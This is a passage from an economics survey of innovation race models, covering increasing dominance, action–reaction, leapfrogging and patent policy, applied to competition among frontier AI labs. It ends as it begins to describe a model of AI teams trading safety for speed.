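| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 96% | 0.38 |

Each firm puts less effort into innovation as imitation gets easier, yet total innovation rises at first. It peaks at an imitation rate of roughly 0.4, where copying accounts for over 40% of all catching up, and then falls. At a rate of 5, almost every industry is neck-and-neck, but a new lead disappears so quickly that hardly any firm tries to gain one.

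In the 2001 model, where gaps can be any size, Aghion, Harris and colleagues found the same pattern. A little imitation almost always raised growth, but a lot always lowered it, towards zero as copying became instant. A little imitation could slow growth only when the two firms' products were close to perfect substitutes and the steps weren't very large.

When the economists let competition and imitation vary together, they found that growth was always fastest under the toughest competition. They concluded that antitrust and patent policy may work better together than alone. Antitrust policy makes it unprofitable for firms to stay level with their rivals, and patents let a firm that pulls ahead keep its lead for a while.

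One way AI firms can imitate a rival is distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, as *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) describes. In step-by-step growth models, distillation could speed up or slow progress, depending on how fast copying already is.

A leader may be able to slow imitation by hiding its technology. In a variant of the model by Aghion, Harris and colleagues, a follower can learn only from technology that the leader has put to use. Leaders in this variant sometimes shelve an innovation to keep it from the follower, but never one that puts them just one step ahead. An AI lab that keeps its strongest model unreleased could be doing the same, though it might have other reasons, such as safety testing or the cost of running the model.

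### Removing the one-step limit

Leaders in the simple model do no research because, by assumption, if a leader took another step, the follower would immediately learn the technology the leader had just left behind. The gap would still be one step, and the leader would have paid for nothing. Aghion, Harris and colleagues also justify the one-step limit as an approximation of a world with very large steps, where a one-step lead already brings in nearly all the available profit and a second step isn't worth paying for.

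The assumption that the leader stops innovating once it is ahead accounts for much of the peak in effort when firms are level. With Δ = 1 and h = 0.1, the two firms' combined effort drops by 80% once a gap opens, and about three-fifths of that drop comes from the leader stopping. The assumption also means that the frontier does not advance until the follower has caught up, and that no follower falls far behind.

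In the 2001 paper's numerical examples, firms do the most research when they are level, even if leaders are free to keep innovating. Leaders still do some research.

Acemoglu and Akcigit (2012), in *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation*, proved a similar result for a model with no limit on the gap between leader and follower. In their main version, as in the 2001 model, a follower catches up with a single success, however far behind it was. If patent protection doesn't depend on the gap, a firm level with its rival innovates faster than any leader and at least as fast as any follower, and a leader slows down as it gets further ahead. With parameters set to produce realistic growth of 1.86% a year, a level firm completes 0.35 steps a year, a leader one step ahead 0.29, and a follower 0.22.

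Effort still peaks when firms are level, but the peak is much lower. The two firms' combined rate of innovation falls by 27% when the first gap opens, compared with 80% in the simple model at Δ = 1, which is the comparable case because level firms earn nothing in this model. The leader also now innovates faster than the follower, and on the assumed cost curve it needs roughly twice as many researchers to do so.

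This advantage disappears as the gap grows. Each extra step adds less to the leader's profit than the one before, so the leader's effort shrinks towards zero. The follower's effort is the same at every gap, because one success always brings it level, so at a large enough gap the follower tries harder than the leader. The model produces increasing dominance at small gaps and action–reaction at large ones, so a leader outspending its closest rival wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two predictions.

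The inverted U is less robust. When Aghion, Harris and colleagues allowed gaps of any size, tougher competition reduced growth only if the steps were far too large to match actual figures for growth and research spending. With more realistic steps, tougher competition always raised growth. Their measure of competition differs from the 2005 paper's, but the result suggests that the falling half of the curve depends heavily on the one-step limit. They did find more cases in which competition reduced growth when they made catching up harder for firms that were further behind.

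The effect of imitation on growth also depends on the model's assumptions. A little imitation usually helps in the 2001 model, but Acemoglu and Akcigit found that weakening patents by the same amount for every leader reduced growth. They attribute this mainly to how fast followers catch up anyway, but catch-up is equally fast in the 2001 model. The results more likely differ because Acemoglu and Akcigit assume perfect substitutes and small steps, which is close to the exception in the 2001 results.

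Growth did rise, to 2.04% a year, when Acemoglu and Akcigit weakened patents only for firms with small leads. In the best policy they found, the patent of a firm one step ahead expires at a rate of 0.71 a year, and that of a firm two steps ahead at 0.08. From three steps on, patents never expire. Firms with long leads do the least research, but protecting them encourages firms with short leads, which work partly for the security that a long lead would bring. Acemoglu and Akcigit call this the trickle-down effect.

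If this applies to AI, copying that erases long leads does more damage to the incentive to innovate than copying that erases short ones. It would discourage both the lab that is far ahead and every lab that hopes to get there.

### When followers catch up slowly

In all the versions so far, a follower needs only one success to catch up with the leader. An AI lab several steps behind might do this with a single strong model, or it might need many releases. Acemoglu and Akcigit also modeled the second possibility, with each success closing the gap by one step. When patents lasted 50 years on average, only 2% of industries were neck-and-neck. Even if effort peaks in such industries, we can infer little from that about an economy that has so few of them.

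Liu, Mian and Sufi (2022), in *Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth*, show how much slow catch-up can change the outcome. In their opening example, a leader earns 1, each level firm earns 0.5, a follower earns nothing, and effort n costs n²/2, as in the simple model at Δ = 0.5. But here a leader can take a second step, and once it is two steps ahead, its lead is permanent. The table compares the two models when there is no imitation and the interest rate is 0.1.

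| Model | Level firm's effort | Leader's effort, one step ahead | Follower's effort, one step behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step limit | 0.90 | 0 (by assumption) | 0.68 |
| Two-step lead is permanent | 3.79 | 3.75 | 1.96 |

(The first row matches the earlier results for h = 0.1 because the interest rate and the imitation rate have the same effect on effort in the simple model. Both make a firm discount the benefits of a lead.)

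The leader now tries almost as hard as a firm level with its rival, and nearly twice as hard as the follower. The leader wants a second step, even though it does not raise current profit, because the leader would then never have to compete again. All firms try much harder than under the one-step limit, since a permanent profit is worth far more than a temporary one.

Whether the leader or the follower exerts more effort depends on how patient the firms are. At an interest rate of 1, the follower's effort is 0.37 and the leader's is 0.15, because a firm that cares little about the future places little value on a permanent lead. As the interest rate falls towards zero, the leader's effort exceeds the follower's by an amount that grows without limit.

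In their full model, Liu and colleagues let the gap grow indefinitely and allow the follower some imitation, so they don't assume that any lead is permanent. They solve it for firms that invest either at full strength or not at all. Beyond a certain gap, the follower gives up. The leader continues for at least as many steps, building a buffer against the costly competition it would face if the firms drew level. Eventually it stops too, because a longer buffer is no longer worth the money. When interest rates are close to zero, the typical follower has stopped investing and growth is slow. Numerical solutions in which investment costs rise gradually gave similar results.

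As in the tug-of-war, patient firms compete so hard when they are level that the follower sees little point in catching up. The simple model also assumes an interest rate near zero, but its followers never give up, because no leader in that model can get more than one step ahead.

These results describe the long run, which may take decades to arrive. Chikis, Goldberg and López-Salido (2023), in *A Comment on “Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth”*, found a time-scale error and some missing terms in the numerical part of Liu and colleagues' paper. After correcting these, they found that a fall in interest rates sets off a boom lasting about 20 years, and that the gap between leaders and followers grows much more slowly than Liu and colleagues reported. Chikis and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical results still hold. But the frontier AI industry is only a few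 years old, so a prediction about where an industry eventually settles may be of little use for understanding it yet.

The conclusion also depends on followers being unable to catch up quickly. *Do Low Interest Rates Harm Innovation, Competition, and Productivity Growth?* compares a case in which followers can only refine their existing technology with one in which they have some chance of a radical innovation that takes them straight to the frontier. Low interest rates entrench the leaders in the first case and raise growth in the second. In estimates from detailed data, the chance of such a leap is high enough that low interest rates raise growth.

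## When leaders pull away and when followers try harder

In the step-by-step growth models, either the leader or the follower may try harder, depending on how patient firms are and how quickly a follower can catch up. Vickers looked for more general conditions in a model of two firms and a series of patents. A better technology becomes available at the start of each period, and the firms bid for it as in an auction, with no luck involved. The winner pays the most that the loser would have paid, and this payment represents its research spending. The winner then has lower production costs than its rival, however far behind it was, so every win by the follower is a leapfrog.

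If the follower wins every auction, the lead alternates, a pattern called action–reaction. If the leader wins every auction, the follower's technology gets more and more out of date, which is called increasing dominance.

Call the new technology N, the leader's current one L and the follower's F, and let π(N, L) be the profit of a firm that has N while its rival has L. In the last auction, the two firms' stakes are

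follower: π(N, L) − π(F, N),

leader: π(N, F) − π(L, N).

The follower therefore has more at stake whenever

π(N, L) + π(L, N) > π(N, F) + π(F, N).

Each side of this inequality is the two firms' combined profit. One of them gets the new technology either way, so the outcome of the auction only affects which technology the loser has. If the follower wins, the loser has the old leader's technology, which is only slightly out of date, whereas if the leader wins, the loser has the follower's older technology. The follower therefore outbids the leader if the two firms earn more together when their technologies are close.

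Vickers worked backwards from the last auction to prove that if this inequality holds for every possible set of technologies, the follower wins every auction, whether or not firms discount the future. A win by the follower also makes the next patent cheaper, because the new leader has less to gain from defending its position against a close rival.

Reversing the inequality doesn't guarantee increasing dominance. A follower with very old technology earns little, so it would bid a lot for the next patent, and the leader would have to spend more to keep it out. The cost of defending a long lead can exceed the extra profit. If a follower earns nothing regardless of how old its technology is, this problem disappears and the leader always wins.

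### The joint-profit effect

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, found a similar tendency when the gap between two firms moves partly by chance and each firm's effort affects the odds. The gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' combined payoff. The joint-profit effect is the part of this tendency that comes from profits on sales, before research costs.

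Suppose a leader earns 10, a follower earns 1, and two firms that are level earn 4 each. If the follower catches up, the leader loses 6 and the follower gains 3. The leader has twice as much at stake, so it tries harder. Now suppose a leader earns 7, a follower earns 4, and two firms that are level earn 6 each. If the follower catches up, the leader loses only 1 and the follower gains 2, so the follower tries harder.

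| | Leader earns | Follower earns | Level firms earn | Combined profit with a gap | Combined profit when level | Leader's chance of taking the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 10 | 1 | 4 each | 11 | 8 | 67% |
| Second case | 7 | 4 | 6 each | 11 | 12 | 33% |

(The last column assumes that a firm's chance of taking the step equals its share of the total effort, as in the worked tug-of-war.)

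The leader's loss minus the follower's gain always equals the firms' combined profit when there is a gap minus their combined profit when they are level. In the first case, 6 − 3 = 11 − 8. The firms act separately, each considering only its own profit, but the one whose success would produce the higher combined profit has more to gain.

### How firms compete, and how far a step takes them

Combined profits can rise or fall as the gap widens, depending on the market. Suppose customers would take 20 million units of a product if it were free, and 1 million fewer for every dollar added to the price. The leader makes a unit for $10 and the follower for $11. If the leader takes the next step, its cost falls to $9. If the follower takes it, its cost falls either to $10, level with the leader, or to $9, ahead of it.

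The firms may compete on price, in which case the one with lower costs charges just under its rival's cost and takes the whole market. Or each may choose how much to produce and let the market set the price, which is gentler competition because both firms can make a profit.

| Firms compete on | If the follower takes the step | Leader's stake | Follower's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | It draws level | $7.7 million | $5.7 million |
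| Quantity | It takes the lead | $9.8 million | $10.6 million |
| Price | It draws level | $18 million | $0 |
| Price | It takes the lead | $18 million | $10 million |

The follower has more at stake than the leader only when competition is gentle and the follower can leapfrog, taking the lead in one step. Neither condition alone is enough for the follower to overtake the leader. Under price competition, the leader has too much to lose, even if the follower can leapfrog.

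Which firm has more at stake also depends on the size of the existing gap. If the follower's cost is $14 instead of $11, the leader has more at stake even in the second row, $19.4 million against the follower's $15.9 million, because winning would make it almost a monopolist. This happens once the follower's cost rises above $12.40. In a market like this one, a follower would overtake a leader that is slightly ahead but fall further behind one with a large lead.

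Vickers suggested, as a conjecture to explore, that price competition leads to increasing dominance and quantity competition to action–reaction. If so, fierce price competition could later leave customers with a dominant firm. That firm's prices might not fall with its costs, because they depend on the costs of a rival that has stopped improving. *The relation between competition and innovation* (Schmutzler, 2010) points in a similar direction, finding that tougher competition is more likely to raise investment by leaders than by laggards.

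But when products differ in quality, price competition alone doesn't determine whether the leader stays ahead. Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1987), in *Sequential Product Innovation and Industry Evolution*, modeled two firms that bid for a series of better products and then compete on price. The leader keeps its position under some conditions and loses it under others. A follower with a worse product can sometimes still profit by selling it at a lower price. Delbono (1989), in *Market Leadership with a Sequence of History Dependent Patent Races*, extended Vickers's model to small innovations that don't let the follower overtake, and also found that the lead could grow or shrink depending on conditions.

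### The cost of being level

Firms may also spend more on research at some gaps than at others. Budd and colleagues call the consequences joint-cost effects, which can reverse the joint-profit effect.

In the second case above, a leader earns 7, a follower 4 and level firms 6 each, and the follower tries harder when one step is left. Suppose instead that two steps are left, that the firms collect their profits after each step, and that a leader's further steps don't increase its profit. If the firms are level after the first step, each will spend 0.75 on the second, because the winner will lead and the loser will follow. If one firm is ahead, the two will spend only 0.67 in total.

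| After the first step | Expected combined profits from both steps | Combined spending on the second step | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 23.0 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
| One firm ahead | 22.7 | 0.7 | 22.0 |

A firm still earns more profit when it is level, but its extra research spending exceeds the extra profit. On the first step, a firm that is ahead therefore has 2.36 at stake and a firm that is behind has 1.86. The leader now tries harder, even though the market has not changed.

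In Rasmusen's model, the leader tries harder than the follower because of this mechanism alone. The model has three states (ahead, level and behind), and the players' combined benefit is the same in each, so there is no joint-profit effect. Rasmusen applied the same reasoning to wars, where a success by the losing side prolongs the suffering of both sides.

Budd and colleagues also describe endpoint effects, another kind of joint-cost effect. Firms get some relief from effort at the ends of the range of possible gaps between them, so their joint costs are lower there and the gap tends to widen. It is hard to say whether a similar effect exists in an industry with no known limit to how far ahead a firm can get.

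Firms' expectations can also sustain a pattern of effort. If both firms expect to compete hard whenever there is a gap, they expect a gap to demand more effort, so the leader gains less by keeping one. This can make the follower work harder than the leader, which confirms the expectation. In numerical simulations, Budd and colleagues found cases where the follower worked harder for this reason even though every other effect favoured the leader. Two industries with the same profits and technology might therefore behave differently.

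### Advantages that build on themselves

The models so far have two firms. In *Investment and market dominance*, Athey and Schmutzler (2001) allowed any number of firms and many kinds of competition, and looked for conditions under which leaders invest more than followers. In the simplest version, a firm invests to lower its existing costs or improve its existing product.

A firm's profit is the number of units it sells multiplied by its margin on each. If the leader sells 10 million units and the follower 2 million, cutting the cost of a unit by $1 is worth at least $10 million to the leader and $2 million to the follower, before either changes its price. A higher margin likewise makes each extra customer more valuable. Past success therefore makes further investment more worthwhile, and a rival's success makes it less so. Athey and Schmutzler found that the leader invests more if

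- a firm gains more from investing the better its own position is,
- it gains less the better its rivals' positions are,
- it gains less the more its rivals are investing, and
- investment doesn't cost the leader much more than it costs the others.

The firms must also be alike apart from their positions, so that a follower in the leader's place would do just as well. Many standard models of competition meet the first three conditions, including some in which firms choose quantities. This doesn't contradict Vickers's result for quantity competition, because in his model the follower's next success takes it past the leader. The older a firm's technology is, the more the firm improves by jumping to the newest. In the worked example, the same change moved the larger stake from the leader to the follower.

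Athey and Schmutzler proved the result for firms that care only about the present or commit to an investment plan in advance. It also holds for two forward-looking firms if their payoffs have a simple quadratic form, but in general it can fail when firms are patient. It can also fail when the leader's investments achieve less than the follower's, for instance because the leader has used up the easy improvements. Athey and Schmutzler cite studies of semiconductors, mainframe computers and aircraft, industries where followers have taken the lead by investing heavily. They also distinguish investing more from gaining market share, since a leader in a growing market can invest more without gaining share.

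Sales themselves may also give a firm an advantage. *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994) models two firms with somewhat different products, where each sale makes a firm's later units cheaper to produce. The firms set prices for a series of buyers whose tastes they can't fully predict. The paper defines increasing dominance as the leader being more likely to win the next sale. In a stronger form, the leader's chance of winning also rises with the size of its lead.

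Cabral and Riordan proved that the stronger form holds if firms care either very little or a great deal about the future. If firms care only about the current sale, the leader can charge less because its costs are lower. Between these extremes, the result can fail. In their examples, where learning ends after two sales, the leader isn't even the favourite to win the next sale. When the stronger form does hold, the firms would be better off if neither could learn, because they give up more profit competing for the advantage than they get from it, but society as a whole still gains from the learning.

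Firms in this kind of race try harder by charging less. *Sacrifice tests for predation in a dynamic pricing model* (2016) separates two motives for doing so. A firm may want to make the sale so it can learn from it, or so its rival can't. A company that sells below cost for either reason is trying hard to win the next step, but its research budget won't show that effort.

A lead can grow even when both firms spend the same amount. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000), each firm has a fixed budget and chooses between two lines of research, one slightly more promising than the other. If both choose the same line, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same. This suits a firm with a long lead, because it has more to lose than to gain from a change. The follower needs the gap to change, so it more often picks the less promising line, and on average it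 falls further behind. Cabral compares this to a race between two sailing boats in which the leader copies its rival's course. He warns that the result may not carry over to more than two competitors.

### When falling behind is the worst outcome

In Vickers's auctions, a new technology arrives every period regardless of which firm wins it, but in Reinganum's model nothing arrives until a firm invents it, so the incumbent is in no hurry to innovate. When Vickers reworked Reinganum's model for an endless series of inventions, the incumbent did no research. Rasmusen objects that such an incumbent isn't really a leader, because its past success brings it no closer to the next invention.

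The strongest case for action–reaction comes from arms races, where falling behind can be dangerous. Koubi (1999), in *Military Technology Races*, points out that a major innovation in weapons could dramatically change the balance of power. The paper's example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme of the 1980s, which might have made Soviet nuclear weapons much less useful if it had succeeded. American spending on military research doubled between 1981 and 1987, while the whole defence budget grew by 38%. These figures are for the country pursuing the breakthrough, so they don't show how a country that falls behind responds.

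In theory, a country that has fallen behind should raise its spending sharply if being behind is far worse than being level, being ahead is only a little better, and it can still end its loss by catching up. In the simple step-by-step model, with no imitation and an interest rate near zero, a follower tries harder than a level firm if the loss from being behind is more than twice the gain from being ahead.

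Suppose being ahead is worth 1 per unit of time, being level 0 and being behind −9. When two rivals are level, each makes an effort of 1.41, at a cost of 1. If one then makes a breakthrough, the other raises its effort to 3.28, at a cost of 5.4. The leader in this model stops completely, but total spending still rises from 2 to 5.4, so effort no longer peaks when the rivals are level.

The discouragement effect depends on the opposite assumption, that a follower gains little until it has caught up and then won another contest. Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, finds that pattern in a race to develop a new weapon. Countries spend most at parity, the leader outspends the laggard, and both speed up when the laggard catches up, much as Harris and Vickers found in 1987. The example above gives a different result because it assumes that being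 behind does great harm. A country that trails in developing a weapon isn't in danger from it until its rival has it.

### What to check in a real industry

These conditions concern profits, costs and the size of steps, so data on an industry can count for or against each of them.

| What to measure | Favours increasing dominance | Favours action–reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Profits before and after a follower catches up | The leader loses more than the follower gains | The follower gains more than the leader loses |
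| The follower's position after one success | Still behind, or level | Ahead |
| Research spending at different gaps | Much higher when firms are level | Similar at every gap, or higher when there is a gap |
| The effect of sales on later costs or quality | Each sale still brings an improvement | Learning has run out, or rivals share it |
| The cost of the same improvement to each firm | Similar for both | Much higher for the leader |
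| Losses from being behind, apart from lost sales | Small, or permanent | Large, but catching up would end them |

In a fast-growing market, both firms' profits may rise after the follower catches up, so the first measurement should compare each firm's profits with what it would have earned had the gap stayed open. Profits should also be calculated before subtracting research spending, which belongs in the third row. A lab that reports a loss because it is training its next model may still be earning a good margin on its current one.

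## Models in which rivals overtake each other without end

A follower leapfrogs if a single success takes it from behind the leader to ahead of it. A follower can also overtake its rival by drawing level and later taking another step, but then it has to win a contest between equals. In the tug-of-war, the cost of that contest discourages followers.

Leapfrogging and step-by-step innovation can look the same from outside a lab, because a new AI model may combine several steps of progress. A lab whose last model trailed its rival's by three points and whose next one leads by two may have drawn level internally weeks before the release.

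### What a follower builds on

Encaoua and Ulph (2000), in *Catching-up or leapfrogging*, separate two assumptions in the usual idea of leapfrogging, that whoever innovates becomes the leader and that the old leader has to leave the market. The older Schumpeterian growth models assume both, so every industry is a monopoly that passes from one firm to the next. Encaoua and Ulph keep only the first assumption, which they call weak leapfrogging. The old leader stays on as a follower and can try to regain the lead.

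Whether a follower can pass the leader depends on what the follower knows when it starts. If each success adds one step, a follower that already understands everything the leader knows will move one step ahead with its next success, while one that lacks only the leader's latest step will draw level.

| Type of model | What the follower builds on | After one success, the follower is | The old leader |
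|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step, slow catch-up | Its own technology | One step closer | Stays |
| Step-by-step, fast catch-up | All but the leader's latest step | Level | Stays |
| Weak leapfrogging | Everything the leader knows | One step ahead | Stays as the follower |
| Older Schumpeterian | Everything the leader knows | One step ahead | Leaves the market |

Encaoua and Ulph combine the two middle rows in one model. As in the simple step-by-step model, the gap never exceeds one step and the leader does no research. A follower that succeeds passes the leader with probability θ, and otherwise draws level. If effort n costs n²/2, a level firm's best effort is still V₁ − V₀, while a follower's is

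n₋₁ = (V₀ − V₋₁) + θ(V₁ − V₀).

The follower now also has a chance of gaining what a level firm would gain from taking the lead. The next table shows an example by Encaoua and Ulph in which almost all the profit comes from leading. A leader earns 3 more than a level firm, which earns only 0.1 more than a follower. (The cost of effort is twice as high as in the formulas.)

| Chance of leapfrogging (θ) | Level firm's effort | Follower's effort | Share of industries that are level | Growth |
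|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 0.74 | 18% | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.88 | 16% | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 5% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0% | 1.02 |

At θ = 1, a follower tries as hard as a level firm, because either is one success away from leading. Level firms try less than they did at θ = 0, because they expect to lose a lead sooner and to fall behind immediately when they lose it. Successes become about 16% rarer, but growth rises by two-thirds because every success now moves the frontier, whereas at θ = 0 half of them only bring a follower level.

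Leapfrogging also removes the Schumpeterian effect. At θ = 1 and an interest rate near zero, the follower's effort depends only on the gap between a leader's profit and a follower's. The prospect of a price war between level firms no longer discourages the follower, because it never expects to be level. In Encaoua and Ulph's simulations, tougher competition widens this gap, so it raises the follower's effort when θ is high but lowers it when θ is low.

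Andrews, in *Two Ways to the Top*, finds a similar trade-off in a race where firms can choose an unconventional line of research. Making that line cheaper raises the follower's effort when the gap is large. It lowers effort when the gap is small, because firms lose less by falling far behind and gain less by getting far ahead.

These results explain why a follower might keep trying, but the one-step limit leaves open why a leader would let it pass.

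### Taking turns in a price war

Giovannetti (2001), in *Perpetual Leapfrogging in Bertrand Duopoly*, finds that a leader who is free to adopt the next technology may still choose to wait. Two firms sell the same product and compete on price. In every period, both decide at the same time whether to pay a fixed cost for the latest technology, so the model does not force them to take turns. The technology lowers the cost of each unit by a given percentage, and once either firm has adopted it, a better one becomes available.

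In the earlier example of price competition, the leader makes a unit for $10 and the follower for $11, and a new technology lowers the cost to $9. If only the follower adopts it, the follower charges just under $10, sells 10 million units and earns $10 million. If only the leader adopts it, the leader still charges just under $11 and sells 9 million units, and its profit rises by $9 million. Either way, the adopter gains a dollar on each unit. The follower gains more in total because it has to price below the leader's $10 cost, and the lower price brings in more customers.

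If adoption costs between $9 million and $10 million, and the firms care only about the current period, the follower adopts and the leader doesn't. Above $10 million, neither does. Below $9 million, there are two equilibria: in one only the follower adopts, and in the other only the leader does. The firms never both adopt, because they would then have equal costs, and the resulting price war would leave no profit to cover the expense.

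In Vickers's auction, the leader had $18 million at stake in the same market and outbid the follower. Winning the patent kept the follower from using it. Here, the leader can't block the follower by buying the technology, because the follower can buy it too. Vickers's result that the leader always stays ahead under price competition therefore depends on the winner having exclusive use of each new technology.

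Giovannetti then considers firms that look ahead, each planning to adopt whenever its costs are higher than its rival's. A leader that expects the follower to adopt gains nothing by adopting too, and a follower that waits only postpones its profit. The firms therefore swap the lead every period, and both make money over time without any agreement.

How long this can last depends on demand. Suppose that a 1% cut in price raises sales by γ%, and that each new technology cuts the unit cost from c to c/(1 + g). The adopter's profit in that period is then

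A × g/(1 + g) × c^(1−γ),

where A measures the size of the market. As technology improves, c falls towards zero. If γ is 1 or more, the profit never shrinks, and the firms can go on leapfrogging each other forever, provided that adoption is cheap enough to begin with. A leader that keeps adopting while its rival stands still is never an equilibrium in this case.

If γ is below 1, lower prices don't bring in enough extra sales to make up for the shrinking margin. With γ = 0.5 and a technology that cuts costs by 20%, profit falls by about 11% with each adoption. Eventually even a permanent lead isn't worth the cost of a new technology, and the last firm to adopt stays ahead for good. Giovannetti proves that alternation up to that point is an equilibrium only for fairly impatient firms. The model keeps the cost of adoption constant. If each generation of AI models cost more to develop than the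 one before, demand would have to respond more strongly for the alternation to continue.

Price competition can also lead to outcomes other than alternation. *The dynamics of Bertrand price competition with cost-reducing investments* studies two firms that invest in a technology whose progress is partly random, and finds a vast number of equilibria. If the firms invest at the same time, the equilibria range from monopoly to competition that leaves neither firm with any profit. If they invest at different times, there are still a great many equilibria, and most involve leapfrogging.

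### When experience holds the leader back

Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, offer another reason for a leader to pass up a new technology. Their model has two countries, called Britain and America. Most of the time, technology improves gradually through experience, and the country that already leads gains the most experience. Occasionally a breakthrough creates a new technology, and experience with the old one is of little use in working with it.

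Suppose a British worker makes 10 units a day with the old technology and an American worker makes 4. With the new technology, either would make 6 at first. The British worker earns $20 a day and the American earns $10.

| | Cost of a unit with the old technology | Cost of a unit with the new technology |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | $2.00 | $3.33 |
| America | $2.50 | $1.67 |

British firms keep the old technology and American firms switch to the new one. At first, American workers are still less productive than British ones and can compete only because their wages are lower. As they gain experience, they make more than 10 units a day and America takes the lead. American wages then rise, and at the next breakthrough American firms may be the ones that keep the old technology.

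British firms could foresee all this and still not switch, because in the model any firm's experience benefits every firm in the same country. No single firm would accept years of higher costs to build up knowledge that the others would share. A government might therefore do better by subsidizing the switch.

The lead changes hands only if wages differ a lot between the two countries and experience with the old technology does not help much with the new one. The new technology must also start out worse for the leader but eventually become much more productive. If it were better from the start, the leader would adopt it too.

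The first of these conditions fits AI labs less well than countries. A lab can't count on paying its researchers half of what its rivals pay, so to profit from an immature technology it would need customers willing to buy a weaker product at a lower price. A lab that can keep what it learns to itself also has more reason than a British firm in the model to accept a temporary setback. The mechanism seems most likely to apply if a lab's researchers can't tell that a new approach will eventually be better, or if switching would endanger income from its current models.

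Leads in this model last a long time, because they end only after a breakthrough and a period of learning. Brezis and colleagues cite the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of output per person, which put the Netherlands about 50% ahead of Britain in 1700 and behind it by 1820. Britain still led America in 1870, but by 1950 America was about 50% ahead.

### A race to get out of reach

In all these models, the follower makes most of the effort to move ahead. Hörner's *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (2004) studies two firms that can both make an effort, whatever the gap between them. The gap is the difference in the number of innovations they have made, and each firm's effort affects how it changes.

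Hörner finds that competition is generally not fiercest when the firms are closest. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead, to secure its lead. It also invests when it is behind, to regain the lead and to stop the rival from pulling further ahead. A step that makes a lead durable can be worth more than one that gains a lead the rival may soon take back. Leaders in Liu and colleagues' model build up a buffer for much the same reason, though there the follower eventually gives up.

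This pattern would be visible in spending. If effort peaks when labs are level, a lab should spend less after it pulls ahead. In Hörner's model, it may spend more instead.

Steinmetz (2008), in *Competition, Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation*, adds a product market to Hörner's model and makes followers catch up one step at a time. If only current research matters, the leader tries harder as its lead grows, because a longer lead delays the return of neck-and-neck competition. It still tries less hard than the follower, so the firms keep overtaking each other. If firms discount the future, the leader's effort can't rise with every increase in its lead, because a firm's value has an upper limit and each further step must eventually add less to it.

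In the version of Steinmetz's model where past research helps with the next innovation, the leader relies on its accumulated knowledge and does less research the further ahead it gets. Effort is highest when the firms are neck and neck. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, point out that small changes in the parameters of a perpetual-race model can determine whether competition lasts or one firm becomes entrenched.

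### Telling a pattern from a coin toss

Brezis and colleagues acknowledge that leapfrogging could also be essentially random, with followers getting lucky and leaders unlucky. The last row of the table describes two equally good labs whose efforts don't depend on the gap between them.

| Mechanism | Length of a lead | Leader's effort | Follower's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak leapfrogging | Until the follower's next success | None, by assumption | About the same as a level firm's |
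| Taking turns to adopt | One period, or permanent once adoption stops | Doesn't adopt | Adopts |
| Experience with the old technology | Until a breakthrough, plus the time needed to learn | Stays with the old technology | Switches to the new one |
| Race to get out of reach | Lasting once the leader is far enough ahead | High when sufficiently far ahead | High while trying to regain the lead |
| Luck alone | Two wins on average | The same at every gap | The same at every gap |

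Luck alone would produce frequent lead changes among evenly matched labs. If two labs are equally likely to produce the next model that takes first place, half of those models will move the lead from one lab to the other. With three equally matched labs, two-thirds will change which lab leads, and with four, three-quarters will.

Suppose 20 more models take first place. If two labs are equally matched, about 10 of those models should move the lead from one lab to the other, but any number from 6 to 14 would be unremarkable. If the follower tried harder and won 60% of the time, the expected number would be 12, well within that range. It would take nearly 200 such models to detect the difference reliably.

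Even perfect alternation might result from release schedules alone. If two equal labs each release a model every six weeks, three weeks apart, and every release beats all earlier ones, the lead changes every three weeks even though neither lab is responding to the other. Conversely, if one lab is better and wins 70% of the time, only 42% of wins change the lead. This pattern could be mistaken for increasing dominance, although neither lab's effort depends on who is ahead.

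But lead changes do help show what followers build on. If each lab advances only from its own technology, many wins just lengthen a lead or narrow a gap. Suppose two labs start level and a fair coin decides who wins each of 20 steps. The lead changes hands only 1.3 times on average if each lab builds on its own technology, compared with 9.5 times if every winner takes the lead. Frequent changes therefore suggest that followers can easily catch up or leapfrog, though they don't show who tries harder.

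Random turnover might also speed up progress. Fang and Denrell (2021), in *Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress*, model an industry in which firms copy the practices of whichever firm is doing best. If the same firm always leads, the others copy its bad practices along with its good ones, and useful ideas from weaker firms disappear. When leadership shifts, firms learn from a wider range of rivals, so the industry can advance faster even if competition does not affect how hard firms try.

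A lab's spending after it loses first place is better evidence of action–reaction than the number of lead changes. But the timing of those changes can help identify Giovannetti's version, in which all leads are equally long. If luck alone decided each win, leads would vary widely in length. With two equally matched labs, half of all leads would end at the next win, and one in eight would last for at least four wins in a row.

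## Race models written for AI, and what they say about the gap

In the models covered so far, a firm chooses how much to spend. In models written for AI, it often also chooses how careful to be, because skipping safety work can get a system finished sooner but may cause a disaster that harms everyone. A change in the gap between labs can then affect both how fast they go and how much risk they take.

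### Close races and cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

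Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. To win, that follower would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader can be as careful as it likes until the follower would rather win, which happens once s exceeds

s = Δ/e.

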